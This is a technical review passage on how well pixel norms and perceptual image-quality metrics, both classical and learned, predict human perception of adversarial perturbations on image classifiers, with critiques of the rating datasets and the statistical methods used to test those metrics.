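*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that better formulas are unlikely to solve this completely. Suppose a distance always placed images of the same object closer together than images of different objects. A program could then label any new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled image, so finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

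Their experiment shows that labels can change even within the budgets that researchers use for MNIST. For each image, they searched for the nearest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to build a perturbation within the budget. They counted the result as a success only when about 70% of the human labellers agreed on the same new digit. With an L∞ cap of 0.3, the usual one for MNIST, 21% of the automatically made images and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. With a cap of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

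One network they tested was proven to keep the same answer on 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the handmade images, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, because it kept giving the original label, as the proof required, even when people saw a different digit.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) extends this check to CIFAR-10 at the usual cap of 8/255. Under attack, a highly robust network mislabelled 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because the raters mostly could not identify the right object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

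About 28% of the network's apparent failures were not adversarial examples in the usual sense, and leaving out these images raised its accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The exact share is uncertain because there were so few raters, and each was either a machine or a person involved in the research. The problem will be smaller for weaker networks, since small changes that leave the object intact are enough to fool them.

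People's categorization of full-size photographs is harder to change, but it can be done. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed online viewers altered photographs of animals for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine categories. Each alteration had an L2 of at most 30 on the 0-to-1 scale, a root-mean-square change of about 20 steps. When an ordinary network guided the alterations, people's answers hardly changed. When a network trained on adversarial examples guided them, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

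Gaziv and colleagues could also steer viewers towards a chosen animal. Viewers picked that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. This is close to an equal-distance test for naming, because both guides had the same budget. The difference in people's answers therefore comes from the pattern of the change.

### Small images, unknown screens and attentive viewers

Many of the labelling results come from images only 28 or 32 pixels wide, which are hard to recognise even when unaltered. In a pilot in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), five people correctly named only 85% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Their accuracy on heavily altered versions fell from 88% at an L2 of 2.5 to 37% at 8 and 9% at 12. With random noise of the same L2, their accuracy was 81%, 44% and 8%, and the sample was too small to tell whether the two kinds of change had different effects. On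 a full-size photograph, people usually notice noise long before it stops them naming the object, so a perturbation budget that preserves the label does not ensure that someone inspecting the image will miss the change.

Most of these studies ran online, so researchers could not control screen brightness, zoom or viewing distance. None of Sen and colleagues' participants used a phone, but anyone who leaned back from the screen would have missed some of the finest noise. Using only three photographs is probably a bigger limitation, since the same 101 × 101 rectangle became visible at 6 steps on the panda and 12 on the cat. Participants could also flip back to the original, which makes a change much easier to spot than it is for an inspector who has only the altered image.

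A median threshold from 42 participants also gives little information about the most attentive viewers, because it marks the point at which half the viewers have already noticed the change. An attacker who posts an image in public has to get it past everyone who sees it. Even if each viewer has only a 10% chance of noticing, and they judge independently, the chance that nobody notices is 35% with ten viewers and about 0.5% with fifty.

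## Laboratory ratings with the original in view

Many attacked images are visibly damaged, but people can still name the object in them. Rating studies measure how bad such damage looks, and three of them deal specifically with adversarial examples.

### Eighteen viewers and six attacks

Fezza and colleagues chose twelve ImageNet photographs that varied widely in colour and detail. They cropped each one to 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of the network under attack (Inception-v3), because resizing would have added other distortions. They then ran six gradient-based attacks on every photograph: FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and MIM, the momentum method that other papers call MI-FGSM. Each attack ran at five strengths, which produced 360 images.

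The attack strengths were chosen to cover everything from invisible to very annoying damage. FGSM's epsilon ranged from 0.002 to 0.4. On the 0-to-1 scale, 0.4 is 102 steps out of 255, more than six times the usual cap for transfer attacks. BIM's largest epsilon was 3, which is wider than the whole range of pixel values and so doesn't constrain the perturbation.

Eighteen people aged 21 to 54, all with tested eyesight and colour vision, rated the images over three sessions. The original was always on the left and the attacked image on the right, and the viewers knew this. They graded each pair from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the change is imperceptible. Fezza and colleagues don't mention any pairs of identical images, so we can't tell from the grades how often viewers who expected damage imagined it. The ratings covered the scale almost evenly, except for a surplus between 4.5 and 5. Most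 of that surplus came from DeepFool, whose strength is hard to adjust and whose changes were often invisible.

The table gives results for nine of the eighteen measures they tested. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference, in grades, between the ratings and the fitted curve's predictions.

| Measure | SROCC | PLCC | Typical error (grades) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.28 |
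| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.36 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.914 | 0.53 |
| VSI | 0.955 | 0.876 | 0.63 |
| GSIM | 0.954 | 0.835 | 0.73 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.942 | 0.858 | 0.68 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 | 0.42 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.885 | 0.61 |
| L∞ | 0.645 | 0.517 | 1.12 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable for judging adversarial examples, although they call L2 acceptable. Their rank correlations don't support so broad a conclusion. L2 ranks the images better than 13 of the 15 full-reference metrics in the study, including SSIM. Only MAD beats it, and PSNR ties with it. On PLCC, L2 still beats seven of the fifteen.

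The conclusion holds for L∞, the norm that most attack papers use as their budget. Within one attack, a larger epsilon usually means worse damage, so L∞ would probably rank the images well. It is less reliable for images from different attacks, because changes with the same L∞ can look very different.

If the scores and ratings roughly follow a joint normal distribution, a metric with an SROCC of 0.973 orders about one pair of images in 14 differently from the ratings. The share is about one in 11 at 0.958 and more than one in four at 0.645.

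Some of the gaps in the table are small enough to be chance. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2025) applies a test for comparing two correlations that share the same set of ratings. The test needs the correlation between the two metrics, which Fezza and colleagues don't report. If I assume it is 0.95, MAD's lead over PSNR gives a test statistic of about 4.3 and L2's lead over SSIM about 4.1, both well above the usual cut-off of 1.96. PSNR's lead over VSI gives 0.7, so those two are effectively tied. However, the test treats all 360 images as independent, when they are 30 versions each of 12 photographs, and so few photographs are weak evidence about photographs in general.

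### Grading changes that nobody notices

Researchers have not agreed on which existing metrics suit adversarial examples. To address this, Mezher, Deng and Karam (2022), in *Visual Quality Assessment of Adversarially Attacked Images*, attacked images with popular and recent methods, asked people to rate the results against the originals, and used the ratings to test popular metrics. They call the collection STAAQ (Subjective Testing Adversarial Attack Quality).

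In *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues object to the rating criteria that both earlier studies followed. Four of the five grades describe visible damage, and every invisible change gets a 5. Ratings on that scale can't show which of two invisible changes is further from being noticed, which designers of stealthy attacks increasingly want to know.

Their own scale has two steps. A viewer sees the original and the attacked image side by side for five seconds. If the viewer notices a difference, the score falls between 0 and 80 according to how annoying it is. If not, the viewer opens a difference map, a grey picture of the change alone:

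map = k · (0.299 · ΔR + 0.587 · ΔG + 0.114 · ΔB)

Here ΔR, ΔG and ΔB are the changes in a pixel's red, green and blue values, and k is the amplification. The viewer starts at k = 5 and raises it until the change shows up in the map.

| Viewer's judgement | Score |
|---|---|
| Very annoying | 0 to under 20 |
| Annoying | 20 to under 40 |
| Slightly annoying | 40 to under 60 |
| Perceptible, but not annoying | 60 to under 80 |
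| Unnoticed, but visible in the 5× map | 80 |
| Visible only in the 10× map | 85 |
| Visible only in the 15× map | 90 |
| Visible only in the 20× map | 95 |
| Invisible even in the 20× map | 100 |

Liu and colleagues divide the scores by 100, so the mean opinion scores in their dataset, APSD, run from 0 to 1.

APSD is much larger than the earlier set. It starts from 400 photographs in over 200 categories, all resized to 512 × 512 pixels. Twelve attacks with a total of 36 settings would give 14,400 images, but Liu and colleagues kept only the 10,586 that changed the network's answer. The attacks included gradient attacks, the Carlini-Wagner attack, four generator-based attacks, two that change scattered pixels, and the Square Attack. Sixty people aged 22 to 30 rated the images in four groups of 15. Each group took a quarter of the photographs, so each person judged about 2,650 images. At five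 seconds per pair, that is nearly four hours of looking, not counting the time to decide. About three fifths of the raters already knew something about adversarial attacks, whereas Fezza and colleagues describe their viewers as naive.

The correlations are lower than in the 360-image study.

| Measure | SROCC | PLCC |
|---|---|---|
| GMSD | 0.889 | 0.790 |
| PSNR | 0.885 | 0.879 |
| L2 | 0.885 | 0.741 |
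| MAD | 0.868 | 0.818 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.853 | 0.698 |
| VSI | 0.830 | 0.712 |
| SSIM | 0.827 | 0.748 |
| L∞ | 0.657 | 0.292 |
| L0 | 0.182 | 0.137 |

GMSD compares the brightness gradients of the two images, as VSI does, but takes the standard deviation of the results instead of an average, so uneven damage worsens an image's score. It ranks APSD's images slightly better than PSNR does, although Liu and colleagues describe PSNR as the best performer overall.

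L0 falls from 0.915 in the smaller study to 0.182 here. Fezza and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, most of which spread their changes over the whole image, so a low count of changed pixels probably meant that much of the perturbation was too weak to register. APSD also contains attacks that drastically change a few pixels. Viewers spot these changes easily, but L0 scores them as tiny. L0's good result in the smaller study therefore came from the choice of attacks.

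Liu and colleagues illustrate PSNR's weakness with two attacked versions of one photograph. FGSM, at an epsilon of 0.04, produced an image with a PSNR of 28.35 dB. GUAP, a generator-based attack used in a mode that shifts parts of the picture, produced one with a slightly worse PSNR of 27.36 dB. Viewers rated the GUAP image higher, giving it a mean score of 0.58, close to the top of the "slightly annoying" band, while the FGSM image scored 0.33, in the "annoying" band. Small shifts can lower PSNR sharply without leaving visible grain. The pair is hand-picked, but by the same bell-curve approximation as before, an SROCC of 0.885 means that PSNR misorders about one pair in seven.

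### How a wide range of strengths raises the correlation

Both datasets range from invisible changes to ruined images, and this wide range alone raises correlations. In an invented example of ten images on the five-grade scale, PSNR ranks the images with the same kind of error throughout, swapping each one with its neighbour.

| Image | MOS | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9 | 46 |
| B | 4.8 | 48 |
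| C | 4.7 | 42 |
| D | 4.6 | 44 |
| E | 4.0 | 37 |
| F | 3.6 | 39 |
| G | 2.9 | 32 |
| H | 2.3 | 34 |
| I | 1.7 | 26 |
| J | 1.2 | 28 |

Every image is one place out, so the squared rank differences sum to 10 and the SROCC is 1 − 60/990 = 0.94. If we keep only A to D, the four images that viewers can barely tell from the original, the squared differences sum to 4 and the SROCC is 1 − 24/60 = 0.60. PSNR ranks those four images no worse than before. The SROCC is lower because the easy comparisons, such as A against J, are gone.

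PLCC behaves in the same way. When a researcher fits predictions to the ratings by least squares, the correlation depends only on the typical error and on σ, the standard deviation of the ratings:

PLCC = √( 1 − error² / σ² )

The PSNR figures from Fezza and colleagues, an error of 0.357 and a PLCC of 0.962, imply that the standard deviation of the ratings (σ) was about 1.3 grades. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 would have a σ of 1.15, so this set is about as varied as a set of images can reasonably be. If the error stayed at 0.357, the PLCC would fall to 0.84 if σ halved to 0.65, and to 0.45 for a group of images with nearly invisible perturbations and a σ of 0.4.

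Statisticians know the effect well. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, discuss a study of diabetic patients whose waist size correlated strongly with body mass index overall (0.85) but weakly in the middle range of body mass. The researchers had concluded that waist measurements mattered most for patients in particular categories. When Bland and Altman split a different population in the same way, the correlation dropped in every group, because a narrower range leaves less variation to explain.

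Mohammadi and colleagues provide real figures for images, though from compression instead of attacks. Their 300 images are compressed versions of five photographs, with damage measured in JND units. They tested 27 metrics on the full set, on the 115 images with damage of up to 1 JND, and on the 185 with more. Every metric had a lower SROCC on each subset than on the full set, though errors often shrank too. For MS-SSIM, the SROCC dropped from 0.927 on the full set to 0.855 on the less damaged images, while its typical error fell from 0.38 to 0.22 JND.

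| Metric | SROCC, all images | Up to 1 JND | Above 1 JND |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.812 | 0.784 | 0.400 |
| VSI | 0.848 | 0.595 | 0.703 |
| SSIM | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.704 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.929 | 0.873 | 0.768 |

A narrower range explains why the numbers in the right-hand columns are lower, but it can't easily explain why the order changes, since all the metrics are tested on the same images. VSI beats PSNR on the full set but does much worse than PSNR on the images with faint changes, which matter most to an attacker. So a metric that does better on a wide-ranging dataset may not do better on changes that people can barely see.

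This also weakens one of the arguments for building APSD. Liu and colleagues re-tested the existing metrics only on images that viewers had found easy to tell apart from the originals (a mean score below 0.8). The metrics again did poorly, which Liu and colleagues took as evidence that people perceive adversarial perturbations quite differently from ordinary damage. But dropping the top of the scale would lower the correlations somewhat even if people perceived both kinds of damage in the same way.

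### What an amplified difference map measures

The upper part of the APSD scale has a separate problem. Once a viewer has failed to notice a change, the score depends on an amplified map of the pixel differences, which doesn't show the photograph. Suppose a viewer can make out a grey pattern on the map when it reaches 25 steps out of 255. Noise of 5 steps will then be visible at 5× amplification, noise of 2.5 steps at 10×, and noise of 1.25 steps only at 20×. The scores are 80, 85 and 95, which depend only on the size of the pixel error.

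Adding the same 1.25-step noise to a photograph of grass and to one of clear sky produces maps that look the same, so both images score 95, although the grass hides noise far better and the change to the sky is much closer to being visible. In this range, a metric that models masking disagrees with the ratings because it accounts for the photograph, while PSNR gets credit for agreeing with ratings that are close to another measure of pixel error. The map also loses some colour changes. Raising a pixel's red value by 8 and lowering its green value by 4 changes the weighted grey value by less than 0.05, so the change stays invisible at any available amplification.

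Liu and colleagues defend the map by arguing that every distortion, including a shift or a warp, produces colour differences between matching pixels, and that a difference becomes visible once it is large enough. The second claim is true of their illustration, a single pixel enlarged into a solid block. In a photograph, how large a pixel's difference must be before it is visible depends on its surroundings.

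Their scores could still be useful to an attacker who worries that an inspector will use software to subtract images or boost contrast. They are less useful for predicting what a person will see. The effect on the published correlations depends on how many images reached the upper range. Most of those images came from the Carlini-Wagner attack and from FGSM at an epsilon of 0.005.

Compression researchers can amplify faint damage while keeping the photograph in view. In the JPEG AIC-3 procedure, which Mohammadi and colleagues describe, they double the difference between the two images in every colour channel and add it back to the original. They also enlarge the picture to twice its size and alternate it with the original ten times a second, so that differences flicker. Viewers see two of these pictures and choose the one that flickers more. The doubled noise remains part of the photograph,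 so texture such as grass can still hide it. Other viewers compare the images without these aids, and a statistical model then converts the boosted results into the units of ordinary viewing. APSD places scores of 79 and 80 next to each other without such a conversion, although one comes from a map and the other from a glance at the photograph.

### Discarded scores and fitted curves

Liu and colleagues also report an unusual rule for discarding scores. For each image, they compute the mean of the 15 raw scores and the 95% confidence interval of that mean, and drop every score outside it. The half-width of the interval is

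δ = 1.96 · σ / √N

where σ is now the standard deviation of the raw scores and N is 15, so δ is about 0.51σ. A confidence interval of this kind describes the uncertainty in an average, which is much narrower than the spread of individual answers. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about two in five lie within half a standard deviation of the mean. The rule would remove roughly nine of the 15 scores for a typical image, and the MOS would rest on the remaining six.

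When viewers disagree, the result is worse. Suppose twelve viewers don't notice a change and score the image 85, while three find it annoying and score it 40. The mean is 76 and the interval runs from about 67 to 85.4. The three low scores fall outside it and are discarded, so the image ends up with 85, in the range that counts as hardly perceptible. For an attack that has to escape everyone's notice, the discarded viewers are the ones who matter. If eight viewers give 65 and seven give 90, the interval runs from 70 to 83 and contains no scores.

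The √N in the printed formula may be a slip. Without it, the limit would be 1.96σ, an ordinary outlier rule that removes about 5% of scores that follow a bell curve, and the three low scores in the first example would be kept. Fezza and colleagues, who cite the same family of international recommendations on rating television pictures, screened whole viewers instead of single scores and found nobody to exclude.

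Liu and colleagues present their confidence intervals as evidence of strong agreement among viewers. Most of the intervals have a total width between 0.08 and 0.18, which implies that the raw scores for one image had a standard deviation of about 8 to 18 points out of 100. Since each band of visible damage is 20 points wide, viewers often disagreed by a whole band.

The PLCC values of the two studies are not comparable either. Fezza and colleagues fitted a curve before computing PLCC, but Liu and colleagues only rescaled each metric's scores to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling has no effect on PLCC, so a curved relation between scores and ratings lowers a metric's result. That is why L2 gets 0.741 and PSNR 0.879 on APSD, although they rank the images identically. Omitting the curve fit also favors metrics trained to predict the ratings directly, such as the model Liu and colleagues trained on APSD,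 because their output is already on the ratings' scale.

Fitting a curve can also inflate the PLCC. *Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration* (2020), which tests metrics on restored photographs, reports that several of them, including MAD, had a high PLCC after fitting but not a correspondingly high rank correlation. The fitted curves were nearly flat among the better images, where the metrics failed to predict quality, and the worse images produced most of the correlation. SROCC is safer for comparing the two attack studies, though it is just as sensitive to the range of damage.

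### What saliency weights and threshold models gained

On ordinary distortions such as blur, compression and noise, the more elaborate indices clearly outperform the simpler ones. Liu and colleagues list SROCC values for three older collections of rated images with these kinds of distortion. The table shows them beside the results on attacked images.

| Measure | LIVE | CSIQ | TID2013 | 360 attacked images | APSD |
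|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.873 | 0.810 | 0.687 | 0.958 | 0.885 |
| SSIM | 0.948 | 0.865 | 0.727 | 0.939 | 0.827 |
| VSI | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.897 | 0.955 | 0.830 |
| MAD | 0.967 | 0.947 | 0.781 | 0.973 | 0.868 |

PSNR comes last in all three older collections, but on attacked images it beats SSIM and VSI in both studies. This is probably because PSNR goes wrong mainly when comparing different kinds of damage, such as blur and noise. The 360 images contain only gradient-based perturbations, most of which look like noise. APSD adds square blocks, scattered pixels and shifted shapes, and PSNR's figure drops there.

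Saliency weighting brought no measurable improvement. VSI, which gives more weight to regions that attract the eye, matches PSNR in the smaller study but does much worse than PSNR on APSD, where it barely beats SSIM. GSIM is a closer comparison because it also compares brightness gradients but uses no saliency map. Its SROCC on the 360 images is 0.954, against 0.955 for VSI. However, neither study had people look at the pictures casually, which is when saliency weights should help most.

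Near-threshold modelling has done better, but unevenly. MAD, which estimates whether texture hides a change before rating how bad the change looks, is the best of all the measures on the 360 images, with an SROCC 0.015 above PSNR's, but on APSD its SROCC is 0.017 below PSNR's. Viewing conditions in both laboratories were favourable to MAD. Fezza and colleagues seated viewers at about seven times the picture's height, and Liu and colleagues at about four times. If "picture" means the photograph and not the screen, stripes one pixel wide reached about 18 cycles per degree in both rooms, close to the 16 that Larson and Chandler assumed when they designed MAD.

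Two features of APSD could explain the reversal. APSD includes block and scattered-pixel attacks, and MAD did poorly on similar damage in Larson and Chandler's own tests. Its ratings for unnoticed changes also come from maps that ignore texture, which penalises metrics that model texture. Liu and colleagues don't report correlations for each attack separately, so the published figures don't show which feature is responsible. If the attack types caused the reversal, MAD remains a good choice for gradient noise and a poor one for block and scattered-pixel attacks. If the maps caused it, MAD may be better than its APSD score suggests, and PSNR worse.

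## Learned metrics, and what happens when a metric becomes the target

The designers of SSIM, VSI and MAD decided in advance which changes should count most. A learned metric gets at least part of that weighting from human judgments. Attack papers now routinely report learned metrics. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) compares attacks on seven full-reference metrics, three of them learned: LPIPS, DISTS and TOPIQ.

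### How LPIPS, DISTS and TOPIQ compare two images

Richard Zhang and four co-authors introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) in 2018. It runs both images through a network trained to classify photographs, often an older one called AlexNet, and compares the network's internal responses instead of the pixels. Each layer of the network produces a grid of positions, with one number per channel at every position. A channel responds to one kind of pattern, such as an edge in a certain direction. LPIPS rescales the numbers at each position so that their squares add up to 1, then computes for each layer

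layer distance = (1/N) · Σ wₖ² · (fₖ − f′ₖ)²

Here f and f′ are the rescaled numbers for the original and the altered image, w is the weight of the channel, and N is the number of positions in the grid. The sum runs over all positions and channels. LPIPS adds up the distances from several layers, five for AlexNet.

For example, at a position with two channels, the original image might have values of 3 and 4, and the altered image 4 and 3. Rescaling turns the original values into 0.6 and 0.8 and the altered ones into 0.8 and 0.6. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the position contributes 1 · 0.04 + 0.25 · 0.04 = 0.05. If the alteration had instead doubled both original values, rescaling would have cancelled the change and the contribution would be zero.

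The LPIPS channel weights are fitted to viewers' judgments in a dataset called BAPPS. Each item has a reference patch and two distorted versions, and viewers chose the version closer to the reference. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes the fitting. LPIPS measures the distance from each version to the reference, a small extra network predicts the viewers' choice from the two distances, and training adjusts the channel weights so that the predictions match the choices as closely as possible.

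DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also uses a network's features, but compares summary measures of each whole feature map instead of differences at matching positions. It therefore tolerates small shifts, and two patches of grass can score as similar even if their blades don't line up. TOPIQ works from the top down, using the deep layers, which represent what the picture shows, to determine which fine-scale differences matter.

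*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) reports that, on 12,227 BAPPS items where all the viewers agreed, LPIPS picked the same version as the viewers 92.4% of the time, DISTS 91.3%, SSIM 80.8% and L2 79.7%. LPIPS has an advantage here because its weights were fitted to the same kind of choices. On TID2013, the collection of ordinary distortions, *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) lists an SROCC of 0.670 for LPIPS, 0.830 for DISTS and 0.915 for TOPIQ. PSNR, which LPIPS was meant to replace, does slightly better than LPIPS on TID2013, at 0.687.

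An LPIPS value also means little without the version used to compute it. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, leave out the fitted weights and take the square root of the total, so a distance of 0.5 in their version is 0.25 before the root. They also found that distances computed with AlexNet are about twice as large as those computed with ResNet-50.

### A2SM: weights that depend on where the noise is

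A2SM (Attention-based Adversarial Stealthiness Assessment Model) is a metric that Liu and colleagues trained on APSD, their collection of rated attacked images. It scores an image in three stages.

In the first stage, two networks process both the clean and the attacked image. A vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other, provides a global description, and a convolutional network, ResNet-50, provides local detail such as texture. Liu and colleagues use only the early layers of each network and keep them fixed during training.

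The second stage subtracts the features of one image from those of the other to get a difference map, then reweights the map twice. The first reweighting uses only the map and emphasizes places where the noise is strong. The second uses the clean image to emphasize the important parts of the picture, since damage there tends to annoy people more. This stage also corrects for small misalignments, which generator-based attacks often cause.

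In the third stage, A2SM gives each patch a score and a weight, then takes the weighted average of the scores, as VSI does with its saliency map. VSI's weights hardly change when the noise is faint, so a patch of sky gets a low weight whether or not it contains grain. A2SM learned its weights from ratings of damage, and they change with the noise.

Suppose a clean-looking bird scores 0.9 and a grainy sky scores 0.3. A fixed map that gives the bird 80% of the weight produces a score of 0.78. Giving the sky 80% instead, because the grain is there, produces 0.42, which is closer to how a viewer who has noticed the grain would rate the image. Liu and colleagues' visualisations are consistent with this. A2SM concentrates its weight on the damaged areas when the damage is obvious, and spreads it over the whole image when the image is nearly clean.

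The gain from the second-stage attention is small, however. A2SM's SROCC on APSD was 0.970 without either reweighting, 0.975 or 0.976 with one of them, and 0.978 with both.

### Training data matters more than design

The data made a much larger difference. The table shows SROCC on APSD for PSNR and for two learned metrics with different training. AHIQ is an earlier metric that also combines a transformer with a convolutional network.

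| Metric | Training data | SROCC on APSD |
|---|---|---|
| A2SM | Attacked images (APSD) | 0.978 |
| AHIQ | Attacked images (APSD) | 0.972 |
| PSNR | None | 0.885 |
| A2SM | Ordinary distortions (TID2013) | 0.875 |
| A2SM | Ordinary distortions (CSIQ) | 0.825 |
| A2SM | Ordinary distortions (LIVE) | 0.770 |
| A2SM | Restored and distorted photographs (PIPAL) | 0.767 |
| AHIQ | Published weights, no retraining | 0.457 |

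Retraining more than doubled AHIQ's correlation, while choosing between AHIQ and A2SM changed it by only 0.006. When trained only on TID2013, A2SM ranked attacked images slightly worse than PSNR, which needs no training. A2SM did even worse after training on PIPAL, which has more than eight times as many images as TID2013, probably because TID2013 contains several kinds of noise that resemble attacks and PIPAL focuses largely on restoration. In the other direction, A2SM trained on APSD reached a correlation of only 0.728 on TID2013 and 0.531 on PIPAL.

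So anyone who applies an off-the-shelf learned metric to adversarial examples should first check what kind of images it was trained on. Liu and colleagues' results on APSD don't include LPIPS or DISTS, the learned metrics that attack papers use most, so we can't tell from the table how those two would perform.

The 0.978 was also measured only on attacks that A2SM had already seen. Liu and colleagues split APSD by photograph, using 60% of the 400 originals for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, so the same attacks could appear in both training and testing, at the same strengths and against the same network. The result shows that A2SM works on new photographs, but the model could have scored well partly by learning each attack's typical pattern and how viewers usually rated it.

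Liu and colleagues argue that the choice of attack changes the look of the noise far more than the choice of target network does. The important test is therefore on an unseen attack, which means training on eleven of the twelve attacks, testing on the twelfth, and repeating this for each attack. Until someone does this, A2SM's lead over PSNR is well supported only for the attacks in APSD. A2SM also learned whatever is odd about the APSD ratings, including the scores viewers gave to amplified difference maps.

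### Two ways to fool a metric

Learned metrics are neural networks, so adversarial examples work on them too. An invisible change can produce a large distance (a false alarm), or a visible change can produce a small one (missed damage). Missed damage is the bigger problem for comparing attacks because it makes an attack look stealthier than it is, but researchers have studied false alarms more.

Ghildyal and Liu tested for false alarms with the 12,227 unanimous BAPPS items. They slightly altered the distorted version closer to the reference until the metric ranked it as the more distant one. PGD could change each value by at most about 4 steps out of 255, while the one-pixel attack changed a single pixel by any amount. The table covers only items the metric ranked correctly before the attack.

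| Metric | Rankings flipped by PGD | Average change by PGD (RMS steps) | Rankings flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISTS | 21% | 2.6 | 67% |
| L2 | 24% | 1.9 | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 1.8 | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 1.3 | 82% |
| WaDIQaM-FR, an earlier learned metric | Over 99% | 0.7 | 31% |

Even the L2 ranking flips in a quarter of cases, but only when the two versions were nearly tied, because a change with a root-mean-square size of 1.9 steps can increase the root-mean-square distance from the reference by at most 1.9 steps. LPIPS has no comparably tight limit on how much such a change can increase the measured distance.

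Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were invisible but did not run a viewing test. That seems reasonable for changes of one or two steps. It is less convincing for the one-pixel attack, because the images were only 64 × 64 pixels and one bright dot can be easy to see.

They also found that attacks on one metric often work on others. They altered 2,726 images to attack LPIPS alone, by shifting pixels slightly and then running 20 steps of PGD, and scored the results with other metrics. The rankings flipped in 33% of cases for DISTS and 43% for a version of LPIPS built on a different network, compared with 26% for SSIM, 16% for MS-SSIM and 12% for L2. Agreement between two learned metrics is therefore not independent evidence.

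Liu and colleagues' test of A2SM shows directly that the metric can miss damage. They took FGSM images from APSD and added a second FGSM perturbation, of about 1.3 steps out of 255, designed to raise A2SM's score. A2SM's scale and the APSD ratings both divide visible damage into bands 0.2 wide.

| Strength of the original FGSM noise (epsilon) | Average rise in A2SM's score |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.090 |
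| 0.01 | 0.183 |
| 0.02 | 0.197 |
| 0.04 | 0.165 |
| 0.08 | 0.089 |

The images had more noise than before, yet at an epsilon of 0.02 their average score rose by almost a band. A stronger attack than FGSM would probably raise the scores further. Liu and colleagues conclude that A2SM is suitable for judging finished images but not for guiding an attack.

No-reference metrics have the same weakness. In *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics to Adversarial Attacks*, Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023) tested 15 such metrics against nine attacks designed to raise a metric's score without improving the picture. All 15 proved susceptible. The researchers rescaled each metric so that its scores before the attack ran from 0 to 1. On this scale, the average rise was 0.10 for the most stable metric, MANIQA, and 2.59 for the least stable, FPR. FPR can thus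 score an attacked image far above any ordinary image in the test. The average rise for CLIP-IQA, which Dai and colleagues use to compare attacks, was 0.26.

Antsiferova and colleagues measured how much the attacks damaged the images with PSNR, SSIM and mean squared error, because untrained formulas are harder to manipulate. The project's website, MSU G&M Lab's *MSU Metrics Robustness Benchmark* (2023), now covers more than 40 metrics, including full-reference ones added in September 2024.

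### Metrics trained to resist attacks

One remedy is adversarial training, which means training the metric on attacked images. R-LPIPS, by Ghazanfari and colleagues, keeps AlexNet's features and refits only the channel weights, while an attack perturbs one of the two distorted patches at every training step.

To show that LPIPS can be fooled, the R-LPIPS paper searched for changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value that made LPIPS as large as possible. Nearly all the resulting images had an LPIPS above 0.5, the point at which people can see a difference according to Laidlaw and colleagues. R-LPIPS stayed far lower on the same images. But 0.05 is about 13 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and viewers in several studies noticed many changes of 8 steps. Some of the large LPIPS values may therefore have been correct, and a metric that stays low on those images isn't necessarily better.

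Under attack, R-LPIPS agreed with human choices modestly more often than LPIPS did. On BAPPS patches with distortions produced by neural networks, an attack of 8/255 lowered LPIPS's agreement with viewers from 83.5% to 70.0%, and R-LPIPS's from 83.0% to 75.2%.

In February 2026, Gushchin and colleagues tested hardened metrics against stronger attacks. They used KADID-10k, a set of about 10,000 images with ordinary distortions, and allowed attacks of up to 8/255. AutoAttack is a bundle of four strong attacks. Their own metric, BiRQA, is a small network that takes four simple maps as input, including an SSIM map, instead of the raw images.

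| Metric | SROCC, no attack | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.893 | 0.542 | 0.260 | 0.239 |
| R-LPIPS | 0.858 | 0.570 | 0.327 | 0.266 |
| LPIPS, anchored training | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.578 | 0.532 |
| TOPIQ | 0.938 | 0.524 | 0.284 | 0.269 |
| TOPIQ, anchored training | 0.911 | 0.847 | 0.584 | 0.576 |
| BiRQA | 0.954 | 0.568 | 0.295 | 0.350 |
| BiRQA, anchored training | 0.941 | 0.832 | 0.610 | 0.597 |

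An attack that raised every score by the same amount would leave the order of the images, and therefore the SROCC, unchanged. The fall to about 0.25 means the attacks change some images' scores much more than others. R-LPIPS is barely better than LPIPS against AutoAttack.

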